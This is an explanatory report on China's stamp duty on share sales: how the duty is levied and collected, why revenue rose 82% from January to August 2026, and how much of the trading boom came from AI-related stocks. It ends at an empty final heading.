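# China's stamp duty on share sales and the AI trading boom of 2026

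## What is China's stamp duty on share sales, and how is it collected?

China's stamp duty on share sales raised 216.0 billion yuan (about $32.3 billion) from January to August 2026, 82% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Ministry of Finance figures in 凤凰网's *财政部：1—8月证券交易印花税2160亿元，同比增长82%* (2026). Shares of companies tied to artificial intelligence (AI) led the trading that produced this increase, and when enthusiasm for them cooled in July, daily trading fell to more than 40% below its June high, according to 金融界's *A股成交萎缩降至三个多月以来最低水平，AI板块情绪降温* (2026).

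The tax is officially called the securities transaction stamp duty. The seller of a share on a mainland Chinese exchange pays 0.05% of the sale price, and the buyer pays nothing. The clearing house collects the tax electronically. The name comes from an older kind of tax on documents, which people paid by sticking government stamps onto the paper, a method Chinese law still allows for contracts.

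Most of the shares subject to the stamp duty are A-shares, which are listed in mainland China and traded in yuan, mainly in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A much smaller class, B-shares, trades on the same two exchanges in US or Hong Kong dollars. Many Chinese companies also have shares listed in Hong Kong or New York, but the duty does not apply to sales there.

Trading value is the total price of all shares traded in a period, with each trade counted once rather than separately for the buyer and the seller. A sale of 1,000 shares at 20 yuan each therefore adds 20,000 yuan. A-share trading value averaged 2.7 trillion yuan a day in the first eight months of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *拆解证券交易印花税高增长的底层逻辑* (2026).

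### The law, the rate and the seller

China charges stamp duty on share sales under the National People's Congress' *Stamp Tax Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), which took effect on 1 July 2022 and replaced a provisional regulation from 1988. The duty applies to transfers of stocks, and of depositary receipts based on stocks, on exchanges and other nationwide trading venues approved by the State Council, China's cabinet. A depositary receipt is a certificate that stands for shares held elsewhere. The tax due is the transaction value multiplied by the rate.

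The rate table in the Chinese text of the law, 全国人民代表大会's *中华人民共和国印花税法* (2021), sets the duty on securities transactions at 0.1%. The Ministry of Finance and the State Taxation Administration halved it to 0.05% from 28 August 2023 in a one-sentence notice, 财政部、税务总局's *财政部 税务总局关于减半征收证券交易印花税的公告* (2023). Their stated purpose was to enliven the capital market and lift investor confidence, and they set no end date. The statutory rate is still 0.1%, so if the government withdrew the relief, the tax on each sale would double without any change to the law.

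The seller-only duty began as a tax cut. Buyer and seller each paid 0.1% until 19 September 2008, when China's Ministry of Finance exempted the buyer through its *Notice Of Cooperation In Adjusting Stamp Duty Rate For Securities Trading* (2008). He Daixin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences quoted in Xinhua's *China halves stamp duty on stock trading to invigorate capital market* (2023), said that this change and an earlier cut in 2008 set off rallies. The 2021 law made the arrangement permanent by placing the duty on the "transferor instead of the transferee".

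Charging the seller is also convenient because the tax can be withheld from the sale proceeds. An investor who buys a share pays the duty once, when they sell it, and not at all if they keep it.

### One sale, from the trade to the treasury

Suppose an investor sells 5,000 shares at 20 yuan each on a Wednesday, for 100,000 yuan in all. The exchange matches the order with a buyer's. Under the Stamp Tax Law the seller's liability arises on the day the transaction is completed, and so does the duty to withhold the tax. The amount is:

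100,000 yuan × 0.05% = 50 yuan

The duty doesn't depend on what the investor originally paid for the shares. The seller owes 50 yuan whether the shares cost 80,000 yuan, for a gain of 20,000 yuan, or 130,000 yuan, for a loss of 30,000 yuan.

The seller does not have to file anything. The law makes the securities depository and clearing institution the withholding agent, which must collect the tax and hand it over. In mainland China this is the China Securities Depository and Clearing Corporation, or ChinaClear, which records who owns which shares and settles accounts between brokers after each day's trading. Customers deal with ChinaClear through their broker. *普通/信用/期权账户佣金及代收税费标准公示* (2023), a list of charges from CICC, one of China's large brokers, includes the duty among the items the firm collects on behalf of others. The customer receives 50 yuan less from the sale, before the other charges.

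ChinaClear must file and hand over the tax it has withheld, along with the bank interest on it, within five days of the end of each week. The 50 yuan from Wednesday's sale is therefore due during the following week. For the contracts and other documents that the same law covers, taxpayers file quarterly, yearly or by transaction, and have 15 days to do so. Because of the short cycle, revenue from the duty reflects market activity unusually quickly, though tax on a sale in the last days of August may not reach the treasury until September.

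The central government has received all of the money since 1 January 2016, under a change announced in the State Council's *Stamp duties from securities trading to belong to central finance* (2015). Until then, local authorities received 3%. In Fujian province, stamp tax receipts grew by only 2.0% in January to July 2026, according to 福建省财政厅's *2026 年 1—7 月全省财政预算执行情况* (2026), which is consistent with this but weak evidence for it. ChinaClear files with the tax office where it is located, so Fujian would probably have received little of the money under any split.

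### Which sales incur the duty

| What the investor sells | China's stamp duty on share sales |
|---|---|
| A-shares | 0.05%, seller only |
| B-shares, preferred shares, depositary receipts | 0.05%, seller only |
| A-shares, through the Hong Kong link | 0.05%, seller only |
| Exchange-traded funds and other listed funds | None |
| Bonds | None |
| Hong Kong-listed shares, through the link | None, but Hong Kong charges its own duty |

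Investors pay no stamp duty when they trade exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of securities whose units trade on an exchange like a single share. The law covers only stocks and stock-based receipts, and CICC accordingly lists a commission for trades in funds and bonds but no stamp duty. Of the law's exclusions, ETFs matter most for interpreting the revenue figures. An investor who buys and sells an AI-themed ETF every day generates no stamp duty through those trades, while one who does the same with a single chipmaker's shares pays on every sale. The fund itself pays the duty when it sells shares from its portfolio on the exchange, as any other seller would.

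Stock Connect, the trading link with Hong Kong, lets investors in Hong Kong trade mainland shares through Hong Kong brokers, and lets mainland investors trade Hong Kong shares through mainland brokers. Investors who sell A-shares from the Hong Kong side pay the same 0.05% duty as sellers in Shanghai, and they don't pay duty on ETFs either, according to the fee table in *Market Turnover* from HKEX, the company that runs Hong Kong's exchange and clearing houses. Collecting the duty from them takes an extra step, in which Hong Kong's clearing house debits it in yuan from its member brokers at the end of the day, according to a circular from HKEX (2023).

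Mainland investors who trade Hong Kong shares pay Hong Kong's stamp duty instead. The rate has been 0.1% on each purchase and each sale since 17 November 2023, according to HKEX's *由 2023 年 11 月 17 日起下調股票交易印花稅* (2023). This tax is not included in the 216.0 billion yuan.

The duty can also apply when no money changes hands. The 2008 notice covered inheritances and gifts of A-shares and B-shares as well as sales. Under the 2021 law, the duty on a transfer without a price is based on the closing price on the last trading day before the transfer is registered, or on the shares' face value if there is no closing price. The law's exemptions are of little use to ordinary traders, since they cover such things as duplicate documents, farmers' sales contracts, interest-free loans and the armed forces. The State Council may grant further relief, which it must report to the legislature's standing committee.

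### Three things it is easily confused with

The duty on share sales is part of the general stamp tax. The same law taxes loan contracts at 0.005% of the loan, contracts for the sale of goods at 0.03% of the price, leases at 0.1% of the rent, and transfers of land-use rights and buildings at 0.05%. The sale of a stake in an unlisted company also falls under this part of the law, at 0.05% of the price. Each party to the document owes tax on the amount that concerns it, so the buyer pays as well as the seller.

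Official policy treats the duty on share sales separately from other stamp tax. 财政部、税务总局's *财政部 税务总局关于进一步支持小微企业和个体工商户发展有关税费政策的公告* (2023) halved the stamp tax for small businesses until the end of 2027 but expressly excluded the duty on securities transactions. The Ministry of Finance publishes figures for both the whole stamp tax and the share duty within it. For January to August 2026, 凤凰网 gives 385.8 billion yuan for the whole stamp tax, up 35.6%, including 216.0 billion from share sales. The growth rates imply that the rest rose by only about 2.4%, close to Fujian's figure.

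Brokers' commission is a price for a service, and the broker keeps it. It falls on purchases as well as sales, and it varies from firm to firm. CICC caps it at 0.3% of the trade, with a minimum of 5 yuan. Three smaller charges go to the exchange, to the China Securities Regulatory Commission and to ChinaClear, and these too apply to both sides of a trade. The first two are the same in Shanghai and Shenzhen, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Fees and Taxes Charged or Collected by SSE* and a similar schedule from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. For the sale of 100,000 yuan of A-shares, the charges compare as follows:

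| Charge | Rate | Amount in yuan | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp duty | 0.05% | 50.00 | Central government |
| Handling fee | 0.00341% | 3.41 | Stock exchange |
| Regulatory fee | 0.002% | 2.00 | Securities regulator |
| Transfer fee | 0.001% | 1.00 | ChinaClear |
| Commission | Up to 0.3% | Up to 300.00 | Broker |

The duty is nearly eight times the three small fees combined. It can be larger or smaller than the broker's commission, depending on what the broker charges and the size of the trade. On a sale of 2,000 yuan, the duty is 1 yuan, which is less than the commission at a broker with a 5-yuan minimum.

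A capital gains tax would apply to profit instead. At an imaginary rate of 20%, the seller who made 20,000 yuan in the example above would owe 4,000 yuan, and the seller who lost 30,000 would owe nothing. The stamp duty takes 50 yuan from each. The broker CITIC Securities lists the two taxes separately in its table of charges for investors using the Hong Kong link, with stamp duty at 0.05% and capital gains tax "Waived". Stamp duty revenue therefore measures how much investors sold and doesn't directly show whether they made money.

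### The revenue formula

What holds for one sale holds for the whole market:

revenue = rate × taxable trading value

Each trade has one seller and is counted once in trading value, so the duty equals the tax rate multiplied by trading value. On a day with 2.7 trillion yuan of A-share trading, the average for the first eight months of 2026, the duty comes to about 1.35 billion yuan. Using a trading total that includes ETFs or bonds would overstate the tax. Using A-share trading alone leaves out the small sums from B-shares and other taxable securities.

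Revenue from the duty depends on both share prices and the number of shares sold, so doubling either one doubles the revenue if the other stays the same. The duty applies each time shares are sold. An investor who sold a 100,000-yuan holding once would pay 50 yuan, while one who sold it and bought it back once a week for 50 weeks would pay 2,500 yuan, or 2.5% of the holding, if the price stayed the same.

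The rate was 0.05% throughout both periods being compared. Apart from small differences in the timing of payments, the 82% increase must have come from a rise in the total value of the shares that investors sold.

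## What did the January to August 2026 figures show?

China's Ministry of Finance reported on 18 September 2026 that stamp duty on share sales raised 216.0 billion yuan from January to August. This was 97.3 billion yuan, or 82%, more than the 118.7 billion reported for the same months of 2025 in Wang's *China's public budget revenue rises to over $2t* (2025). Total tax revenue grew 6.6% over the same period. 太原新闻网's *今年前8个月证券交易印花税同比增长82%* (2026) attributed the rise in stamp duty mainly to higher share trading value.

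Wang reported that revenue for January to August 2025 was already 81.7% higher than a year earlier, which puts the figure for the same months of 2024 at about 65 billion yuan. After a second increase of about 82%, revenue for January to August 2026 was 3.3 times its 2024 level.

The dollar value depends on the exchange rate used. At the central bank's reference rate of 6.7787 yuan per dollar on 4 September, reported in Business Today's *China Sets Yuan Midpoint Stronger At 6.77 Against US Dollar* (2026), 216.0 billion yuan is $31.9 billion. The yuan was stronger at the market rate, which was 6.7218 on 1 September according to Sxcoal's *China's yuan central parity rate weakens to 6.7829 per dollar* (2026), and it kept rising that month. The figure of $32.3 billion corresponds to a rate of about 6.69, close to the market rate when the ministry released the data.

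### Revenue month by month

The ministry reports revenue as a running total for the year to date, so a single month's revenue is the difference between two totals. It reports January and February together. Amounts in the table below are in billions of yuan, and most of the 2025 figures were worked back from the published growth rates.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Growth in the month | Total since January 2026 | Growth of the total |
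|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 23.8 | 49.9 | 110% | 49.9 | 110% |
| March | 17.3 | 23.4 | 35% | 73.3 | 78.1% |
| April | 12.4 | 20.2 | 63% | 93.5 | 74.8% |
| May | 13.3 | 32.7 | 146% | 126.2 | 88.8% |
| June | 11.7 | 28.7 | 145% | 154.9 | 97.3% |
| July | 15.1 | 31.5 | 109% | 186.4 | 99.2% |
| August | 25.1 | 29.6 | 18% | 216.0 | 82.0% |

Revenue more than doubled in the first two months and then grew more slowly in March. That brought growth down to 78.1% for the first quarter, the rate in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Finance* (2026), and to 74.8% for January to April, according to 每经网. May was the strongest single month. Its 32.7 billion yuan was more than any month of 2025 had produced, as 陈俊兰 (2026) pointed out in *前五月证券交易印花税高增长88.8%，是何原因收入创四年新高？*

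Revenue from the duty grew 97.3% year on year in the first half of 2026. *财政部：上半年证券交易印花税同比增长97.3%* (陈益刊, 2026) attributes this to active share trading. Revenue for January to July nearly doubled, rising 99.2% from a year earlier (金融界, 2026, *财政部：1—7月证券交易印花税1864亿元 同比增长99.2%*). This was the highest growth rate since the 110% of January and February. The rate fell by 17 percentage points the following month.

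### Why growth slowed to 82%

Most of that fall is a base effect, a change in a growth rate caused by an unusually high or low figure a year earlier. In August 2025, daily trading was heading for a monthly record of about 2.2 trillion yuan, and the CSI 300, an index of 300 large mainland companies, had gained nearly 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Monthly Stock Turnover Set for Record as Bull Run Extends* (2025). The duty raised 25.1 billion yuan that month, more than three times as much as in August 2024, according to the news agency Cailian Press's *证券交易印花税增速放缓，却非年内最低，为何与年内最低成交量背离了？* (2026). It had raised only 15.1 billion yuan in July 2025.

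August 2026, at 29.6 billion yuan, was therefore only 18% above the year before. The growth of the running total is an average of the growth in its parts, weighted by how much each part contributed in 2025. January to July made up 78.8% of the 2025 total and August made up 21.2%:

(78.8% × 99.2%) + (21.2% × 17.9%) = 82%

Revenue also fell by 6% from July to August 2026, but this had a small effect on the growth rate. If August revenue had matched July's 31.5 billion yuan, growth for the eight months would have been 83.6%. If August 2025 revenue had only matched that of July 2025, growth would have been 98.7%, almost unchanged from the month before. To keep growth at 99.2% given the actual revenue in August 2025, the tax would have had to raise about 50 billion yuan in August 2026, 50% more than in the best month of the year.

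The same effect had made growth look stronger earlier in 2026. June revenue was 12% lower than May's but 145% higher than a year earlier, because June 2025 revenue was so low. The base stayed high after August because September 2025 had been that year's best month, and growth for the first nine months of 2026 dropped to 65.1%, according to 金融界's *财政部：前三季度证券交易印花税2391亿元 同比增长65.1%* (2026).

### Does the revenue match the trading?

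Because the rate is fixed, anyone can check the revenue against the value of trading. Cailian Press put A-share trading value for January to August 2026 at about 427 trillion yuan, which gives:

427 trillion yuan × 0.05% = 213.5 billion yuan

The treasury received 216.0 billion yuan, 1.2% more than the duty rate implies for 427 trillion yuan of taxable trading. The two amounts are close enough to confirm that the duty works as the law describes and that the trading figure is roughly right.

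The 2025 figures fit less well. Cailian Press reported that trading value grew 71.7%, which implies a 2025 figure of about 248.7 trillion yuan. At 0.05%, that should have produced 124.3 billion yuan, but the treasury received 118.7 billion, 4.5% less. Revenue grew faster than trading because it was slightly above the calculated amount in 2026 and well below it in 2025. If 2025 revenue had matched the calculation, revenue would have grown about 74%, close to the growth in trading.

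Splitting each year at the end of June narrows down when the gap appeared. Trading value in the first half of 2026 was 317.5 trillion yuan, up 96%, according to Yicai's *Chinese Equity Market Turnover Doubles in First Half on Tech Stocks* (2026). The other trading values in this table follow from that figure, the eight-month total and the two growth rates. Trading is in trillions of yuan and tax in billions, and rounding causes small differences.

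| Period | Trading value | Tax at 0.05% | Tax received | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 162.0 | 81.0 | 78.5 | −2.5 |
| July–August 2025 | 86.7 | 43.3 | 40.2 | −3.1 |
| January–June 2026 | 317.5 | 158.8 | 154.9 | −3.9 |
| July–August 2026 | 109.5 | 54.8 | 61.1 | +6.3 |

In the first half of the year, stamp duty revenue and trading value grew at almost the same rate, 97.3% and 96%. In July and August, revenue rose 52% from a year earlier, while trading value rose only 26%. Those two months therefore account for almost all of the difference between revenue growth of 82% and trading growth of 72% from January to August.

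Cailian Press said three things might make a month's revenue diverge from its trading: when the treasury books the money, settlement that runs past the end of the month, and differences in what the statistics cover. It did not estimate the size of these effects, so how much each contributed can only be inferred. Some delay is normal because the Stamp Tax Law sets a weekly payment schedule.

Coverage is probably the smaller factor. A-share trading value leaves out B-shares and other securities. That would make revenue higher than the calculation, so it can't explain why revenue was lower in 2025. A difference in coverage that stayed the same from year to year would also barely affect growth rates.

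The timing of tax payments fits better, because trading was rising in August 2025 and cooling in the summer of 2026. Tax on the last sales of August 2025 reached the treasury after the count had closed. A week of trading at that month's pace carried nearly 6 billion yuan of tax, about as much as the whole shortfall for the year to August, although some tax from late December 2024 would have arrived in January to offset it. In the summer of 2026, tax on earlier, busier weeks was still coming in while new sales were adding less.

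### August 2026 as a test of the lag

The mismatch between trading and tax receipts was clearest in August 2026. Trading value averaged 2.25 trillion yuan a day, a low for the year according to Cailian Press, and slightly below the 2.3 trillion reported for August 2025 in Yicai Global's *China’s Broad Fiscal Revenue Grows in Jan.-Sept. for First Time This Year*. Both months had 21 trading days, so the tax on their sales should have been about the same, yet the treasury received 18% more in August 2026. It also received more that month than in June, when trading was heavier.

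If the tax arrived with a delay, August's revenue should track July's trading more closely than August's. The next table makes that comparison for August in both years and for May 2026. 陈俊兰 put daily trading in May 2026 at 3.20 trillion yuan, 36% more than in April. Amounts are in billions of yuan, and all columns except the last are estimates.

| Month | Tax on the month's own trading | Tax on the previous month's trading | Tax received |
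|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 24.2 | 19.2 | 25.1 |
| May 2026 | 28.8 | 24.7 | 32.7 |
| August 2026 | 23.6 | 31.1 | 29.6 |

The August 2026 figures fit a delay between share sales and receipt of the tax. The 29.6 billion yuan received that month was far more than August's sales would have produced, but close to the tax on July's. September's revenue of 23.1 billion yuan was close to the tax on August's sales, although low trading in September could have produced the same result.

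But the delay seems to vary. Revenue in August 2025 matched that month's own trading, and with a month's delay it would have been about 6 billion yuan lower. Revenue in May 2026 was higher than the tax calculated from either that month's trading or April's. April's revenue had been about 4.5 billion yuan below its calculated tax, so some of that tax probably arrived in May. Over the two months together, the treasury received 52.9 billion yuan, against a calculated 53.5 billion.

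The weekly deadline in the law is also too short to explain August 2026 by itself. Replacing an average week of August trading with one from July adds only about 1 billion yuan in duty, and the gap was 6 billion. The rest may come from how the treasury books its receipts, but none of the published explanations are that detailed. As a guide to the market, a single month's duty can be off by several billion yuan in either direction, while errors over half a year have been about 3%. Cailian Press likewise advised readers to look at the trend in revenue alongside trading value rather than judge the market by one month's tax.

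### Comparison with earlier booms

The 216.0 billion yuan raised in eight months was more than the duty raised in all of 2025, which was 203.5 billion yuan according to the budget report that the Ministry of Finance (2026) presented in March. Annual trading value first passed 400 trillion yuan in 2025 and had reached 405.87 trillion by 22 December, according to Jiang's *China A-share trading value crosses 400 trillion yuan mark in 2025* (2025). Investors traded more than that in the first eight months of 2026.

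China halved the stamp duty rate in August 2023, its first cut in 15 years (International Tax Review, *China cuts tax on stock trading for first time in 15 years*), so comparisons with figures from before then have to allow for the change.

| Period | Rate | Trading value (trillion yuan) | Revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2015 | 0.1% | 138.0 | About 138 |
| January–June 2026 | 0.05% | 317.5 | 154.9 |
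| January–August 2022 | 0.1% | — | 206.9 |
| January–August 2026 | 0.05% | 427 | 216.0 |

In January to August 2022 the duty raised 206.9 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's stamp tax revenue up in January-August* (2022). That was up just 3.9% on the year before, and 2022 was not seen as a boom year for the tax. The 2026 figure is only 4% higher, but sellers in 2026 paid half the rate. At the old rate, the trading of January to August 2026 would have raised more than 430 billion yuan, assuming the higher tax did not reduce trading. Much of the 82% growth since 2025 has therefore made up for revenue the government gave up when it halved the rate.

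The last boom on a similar scale was in the first half of 2015, when trading value reached 137.95 trillion yuan and the duty came to about 138 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *Stock trading stamp tax at record high* (2015). The tax figure, from the data provider Wind, is exactly 0.1% of the trading value, so it was probably calculated from that value rather than from treasury receipts. Trading in the first half of 2026 was 2.3 times as large and raised about 12% more tax. The 2015 boom was much more sudden, with trading value up 545% on the year before, compared with 96% in 2026.

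These totals are in yuan and are not adjusted for the growth of the market. The combined value of mainland-listed companies passed 100 trillion yuan for the first time in August 2025, according to Yicai Global, and a larger market produces more trading even if investors sell no more often. The turnover rate corrects for this by dividing trading value by the market value of the shares. Jiang reported that the rate was on track in 2025 for its highest level since 2016, so it did not set a record that year, although trading value did.

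## How much of the trading was about AI?

AI stocks probably accounted for more than half of the growth in A-share trading between January–August 2025 and the same months of 2026, and perhaps three-quarters. That estimate uses a definition of an AI company from the US investment bank Goldman Sachs, which is broad enough to include a carmaker and a drug research firm. A stricter definition could bring the share below half. The figures are also stronger evidence of which shares investors traded than of why they traded so much more.

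### The rally from January 2025 to June 2026

The Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and powerful AI model, in January 2025. Nvidia, the US company whose chips power most AI, then lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026). Goldman treats this as the start of China's AI boom. Chinese AI companies had gained nearly $5 trillion in market value by October 2026, about $2.8 trillion from rising share prices and $2 trillion from new listings, according to 赵 in *AI重塑中国股市格局！高盛详解中国AI投资双主线*.

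*In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters analysis published in The Straits Times, dates the start of the wider rally to the autumn of 2024, when the government promised economic stimulus, so shares were already rising when R1 appeared.

The CSI 300 peaked on 22 June 2026, roughly 29% above its end-2024 level of about 3,935. On 22 October it closed at 4,036.30, 20.2% below that peak, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Estimates $2.4 Trillion Loss in China's Mainland Share-Market Value* (2026), which puts the peak at about 5,060.

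Technology shares rose much faster. China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026) reported that the STAR 50, an index of the 50 largest companies on Shanghai's technology board, later fell by nearly 40% and lost all its gains for 2026. A 40% fall back to where it started the year implies an earlier rise of about two-thirds. At its high, the STAR 50 traded at nearly 250 times its companies' annual earnings, while the Nasdaq 100, a US technology index, trades at about 30 times.

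AI companies with large overseas sales rose much more than those focused on the Chinese market. Goldman identified more than 360 AI companies that earn over 40% of their revenue abroad, mostly makers of AI infrastructure and power equipment. *高盛：AI已改写中国股市格局* (冯, 2026) reports that their shares returned 126% from the start of 2025 to June 2026, 84 percentage points more than those of the domestically focused group. That group, which contained more than 880 companies, therefore returned about 42%, not far ahead of the CSI 300.

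Investors regarded the exporters as a way to profit from AI spending in the West, so a good part of what they called China's AI boom was a bet on American data centres. Two of the best-known exporters, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, make the optical parts that carry data inside data centres. Another large supplier, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn Industrial Internet, more than tripled its revenue from AI servers for cloud companies in the first half of 2026, according to Securities Daily's *中报业绩彰显沪市科创势能不断积聚* (2026).

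### The big listings

Investors also traded shares in companies that had listed within the past year or two. Shares in the AI chip designers MetaX and Moore Threads rose about 700% and 400% on their first days of trading in 2025. The robot maker Unitree listed in August 2026, after small investors applied for 8,000 times as many shares as it offered them.

The largest listing was CXMT, China's biggest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and servers. It joined Shanghai's technology board on 27 July 2026 and raised 57.9 billion yuan, a record for the board. An extra allotment of shares in August brought the total to 66.6 billion. The share price rose 466% on the first day, which made CXMT the most valuable A-share company at 3.28 trillion yuan, according to 金融界's *上半年日赚4.28亿元，长鑫科技半年报出炉* (2026). Its value later passed 4 trillion yuan. On 21 August, the Shanghai exchange accepted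 a listing application from YMTC, which makes the other main type of memory chip.

New listings add to stamp duty only through the trading that follows them, since the duty falls on sales of existing shares and not on the money a company raises. CXMT listed after trading had peaked, so it did not contribute to the record trading in May and June, although it may have supported trading in August.

Listings by AI companies were still a small part of the market for new shares. They accounted for 13% of the money raised in 2026 to date, up from 4% in 2024, according to 信報's *高盛:中國AI股創造近39萬億市值*.

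### Goldman's 42% and 57%

The most widely repeated estimate comes from an October 2026 Goldman report, in which AI companies made up 42% of the market value of Chinese shares, up from about 20% in 2024, and 57% of trading. Reuters carried the estimate in an analysis on 26 October, which The Straits Times published the next day. Reuters said the figures cover A-shares and H-shares, the Hong Kong-listed shares of mainland companies, but didn't define an AI company.

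Goldman's own definition is broad. Its full list has more than 3,000 stocks, over 1,700 of them worth more than $100 million each, and sorts them into five layers: power, semiconductors, infrastructure, models and applications. About 5,400 companies had shares on mainland exchanges in 2025, so a list this long covers a large part of the market.

The bank's selection of 50 favourite AI stocks shows more clearly what the label includes. Some are obvious choices, such as the chip designer Cambricon and the model developer Zhipu. The selection also includes the battery maker CATL, the carmaker BYD, the engine maker Weichai Power and the drug research company WuXi AppTec, according to 金融界's *高盛更新“中国精选AI组合”名单* (2026). Companies that mainly develop AI models make up only 1.2% of the portfolio. On average, 58% of the 50 companies' revenue comes directly from AI, 赵 reported, and the share is probably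 lower across the full list.

If Goldman counted all trading in BYD, its 57% includes purchases by investors who may have been thinking about electric cars rather than AI. Goldman weighted each company by how much of its business is AI when it calculated the $7.6 trillion total market value of Chinese AI companies, but it is unclear whether it did the same for the trading figure.

Goldman's totals also vary a good deal between reports. In early July 2026, close to the market's peak, a different Goldman analyst put the value of China's AI sector at only about $4 trillion, according to 财联社's *高盛发声：做多中国AI价值链* (2026). New listings can explain some of the increase to $7.6 trillion, but share prices had fallen since July, so most of it must reflect a longer list of companies or a different method. With the July total, the AI share of market value would be closer to 20% than to 42%. Both reports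 recommended Chinese AI shares to clients, which gave their writers some reason to present the sector as large and important.

Including Hong Kong matters less than the definition. Trading there averaged 283 billion Hong Kong dollars a day in the first half of 2026, or about 0.24 trillion yuan, compared with an average of 2.7 trillion yuan for A-shares from January to August. Hong Kong therefore made up about 8% of the two combined. To produce Goldman's overall figure, AI's share of mainland trading would have to be between 53%, if all Hong Kong trading was in AI stocks, and 62%, if none was.

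The gap between 42% and 57% is informative in itself, because it shows how much more often AI shares changed hands. Dividing each group's share of trading by its share of market value gives its relative turnover rate:

AI stocks: 57% ÷ 42% = 1.36

Other stocks: 43% ÷ 58% = 0.74

Relative to their market value, AI shares traded about 1.8 times as much as other shares, so they accounted for a larger part of the stamp duty than of the market's total value.

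### Were profits behind it?

Investors had some reason to be enthusiastic. Companies on Shanghai's technology board reported a combined net profit of 144.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, up 437.6% from a year earlier, although most of the increase came from one company.

CXMT made a net profit of 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, after losing 2.3 billion a year earlier, according to *业绩炸裂，半年净赚776亿元* (黄, 2026). The growth rate implies that the whole board earned about 27 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, less than 1% of the profit of all mainland-listed companies. Amounts below are in billions of yuan, and the 2025 figures assume that the exchange counted CXMT in both years.

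| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole technology board | 27.0 | 144.9 | 438% |
| CXMT | −2.3 | 77.6 | From loss to profit |
| All other companies | 29.3 | 67.3 | 130% |

CXMT accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in the board's profit, although its shares began trading four weeks after the half-year ended. Without CXMT, the board's profit still more than doubled.

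AI was partly responsible for CXMT's profit. The company says growing worldwide demand for computing power and changes in what the large global manufacturers produced led to a shortage of DRAM and a steep rise in its price. CXMT kept 84.8% of its main revenue after production costs, compared with about 41% in 2025, according to Securities Times' *长鑫科技上市后首份半年报亮眼* (2026). However, the company sells memory for phones and personal computers as well as for servers, and it warned investors that large price increases could not continue.

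The companies that design AI chips are much smaller. Four of them, including Cambricon and Hygon, had combined first-half revenue of 18.2 billion yuan, up 82%, compared with 150.3 billion for CXMT. Cambricon's profit rose 123% to 2.3 billion yuan, while Moore Threads still made a small loss, according to Shanghai Securities News' *科创板公司交出上半年新质“答卷”* (2026).

Some of the other gains had nothing to do with AI. The drug company RemeGen went from a loss to a profit of 4.7 billion yuan after it licensed a cancer drug to the US company AbbVie for $650 million upfront. RemeGen accounted for at least 12% of the board's profit growth outside CXMT.

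Profits in the rest of the market grew much less. The combined profit of all mainland-listed companies rose 19.5%, but the median company's profit rose only 0.9%, and just four in ten companies increased their profit, according to 第一财经's *上半年全市场上市公司营收超37万亿元* (2026). CXMT accounts for about one-seventh of the increase across the market. These results fit a boom concentrated in a few industries and give little reason for heavier trading in ordinary companies.

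Current profits also cannot explain how high the prices of technology shares rose. At a price of nearly 250 times earnings, investors were paying mostly for profits they expected later.

### Savings, reforms and borrowed money

Chinese financial newspapers have offered explanations in which AI plays a smaller part. Securities Daily attributes the growth in stamp duty to market reforms, better listed companies and a shift in household savings. It argues that shares became more attractive as interest on deposits and similar products fell, and that early gains then drew in more buyers. Investors opened new accounts at a high rate throughout 2026.

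The savings argument plausibly explains why households had money to invest in shares, especially given China's housing slump, since property had long been the main alternative to bank deposits. It explains the timing less well, because deposit rates and house prices change slowly, whereas daily trading dropped sharply when enthusiasm for AI cooled in July. It also doesn't explain why investors preferred optical parts and memory chips to banks or food companies.

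Market reform is harder to separate from AI. One of the reforms Securities Daily describes opened a listing route on Shanghai's technology board to more AI companies, and another made it easier for unprofitable companies to list on ChiNext, Shenzhen's growth board. The newspaper's argument about better companies also relies on the technology board's 437.6% profit growth, most of which came from CXMT. The government also supported the industry directly, for example through a 60-billion-yuan AI investment fund. Chen Wensheng, a small business owner in Hainan province, told Reuters that apparent official support for companies such as Unitree had encouraged him to buy.

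Borrowed money probably made the boom bigger, because investors who borrow can trade more shares than those who use only their own savings. In July 2026 Goldman rejected the idea that Chinese AI stocks as a whole were in a bubble, but it saw overheating in semiconductors and in some A-share hardware companies, where borrowing was rising at a somewhat worrying speed, according to 信報's *大行報告丨高盛:國際投資者對中國AI股票配置明顯不足*. Borrowers still had to choose which shares to buy, and many chose AI, so credit is better understood as amplifying the AI rally than as an alternative explanation for it.

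### The contrast with Hong Kong

Many large Chinese AI companies, including Tencent, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax, are listed in Hong Kong, but average daily trading there rose only 13% in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong's stock market hits new turnover record in June* (2026), while A-share trading almost doubled. Trading in exchange-traded products in Hong Kong, mainly ETFs, rose 32%, so trading in ordinary shares must have grown by less than 13%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that enthusiasm for Chinese AI was not enough on its own to produce a trading boom.

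Part of the contrast comes from Hong Kong's high starting point, since trading there had already more than doubled in the first half of 2025. It still reached a record in 2026, with 319.1 billion Hong Kong dollars a day in June.

The two markets also offer different kinds of AI company. Hong Kong has most of the large internet platforms and model developers, whose shares lagged behind those of mainland hardware makers. Some of the money going into Chinese AI shares reached Hong Kong only after the mainland's peak. On 8 July the main index of Chinese companies listed there rose as much as 4.5% during the day, as investors sold shares in Korean memory makers and looked for cheaper AI shares.

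Two explanations remain for the mainland's much larger increase. Investors may have wanted shares in AI hardware companies in particular, and mainland exchanges were the place to buy them. Or the extra trading may have come from conditions inside mainland China, such as low deposit rates and easy credit. Both could be true, and the Hong Kong figures cannot distinguish between them. But the figures are evidence against the simplest version of the AI explanation, that excitement about Chinese AI raised trading wherever the shares were listed.

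### How much of the increase could AI explain?

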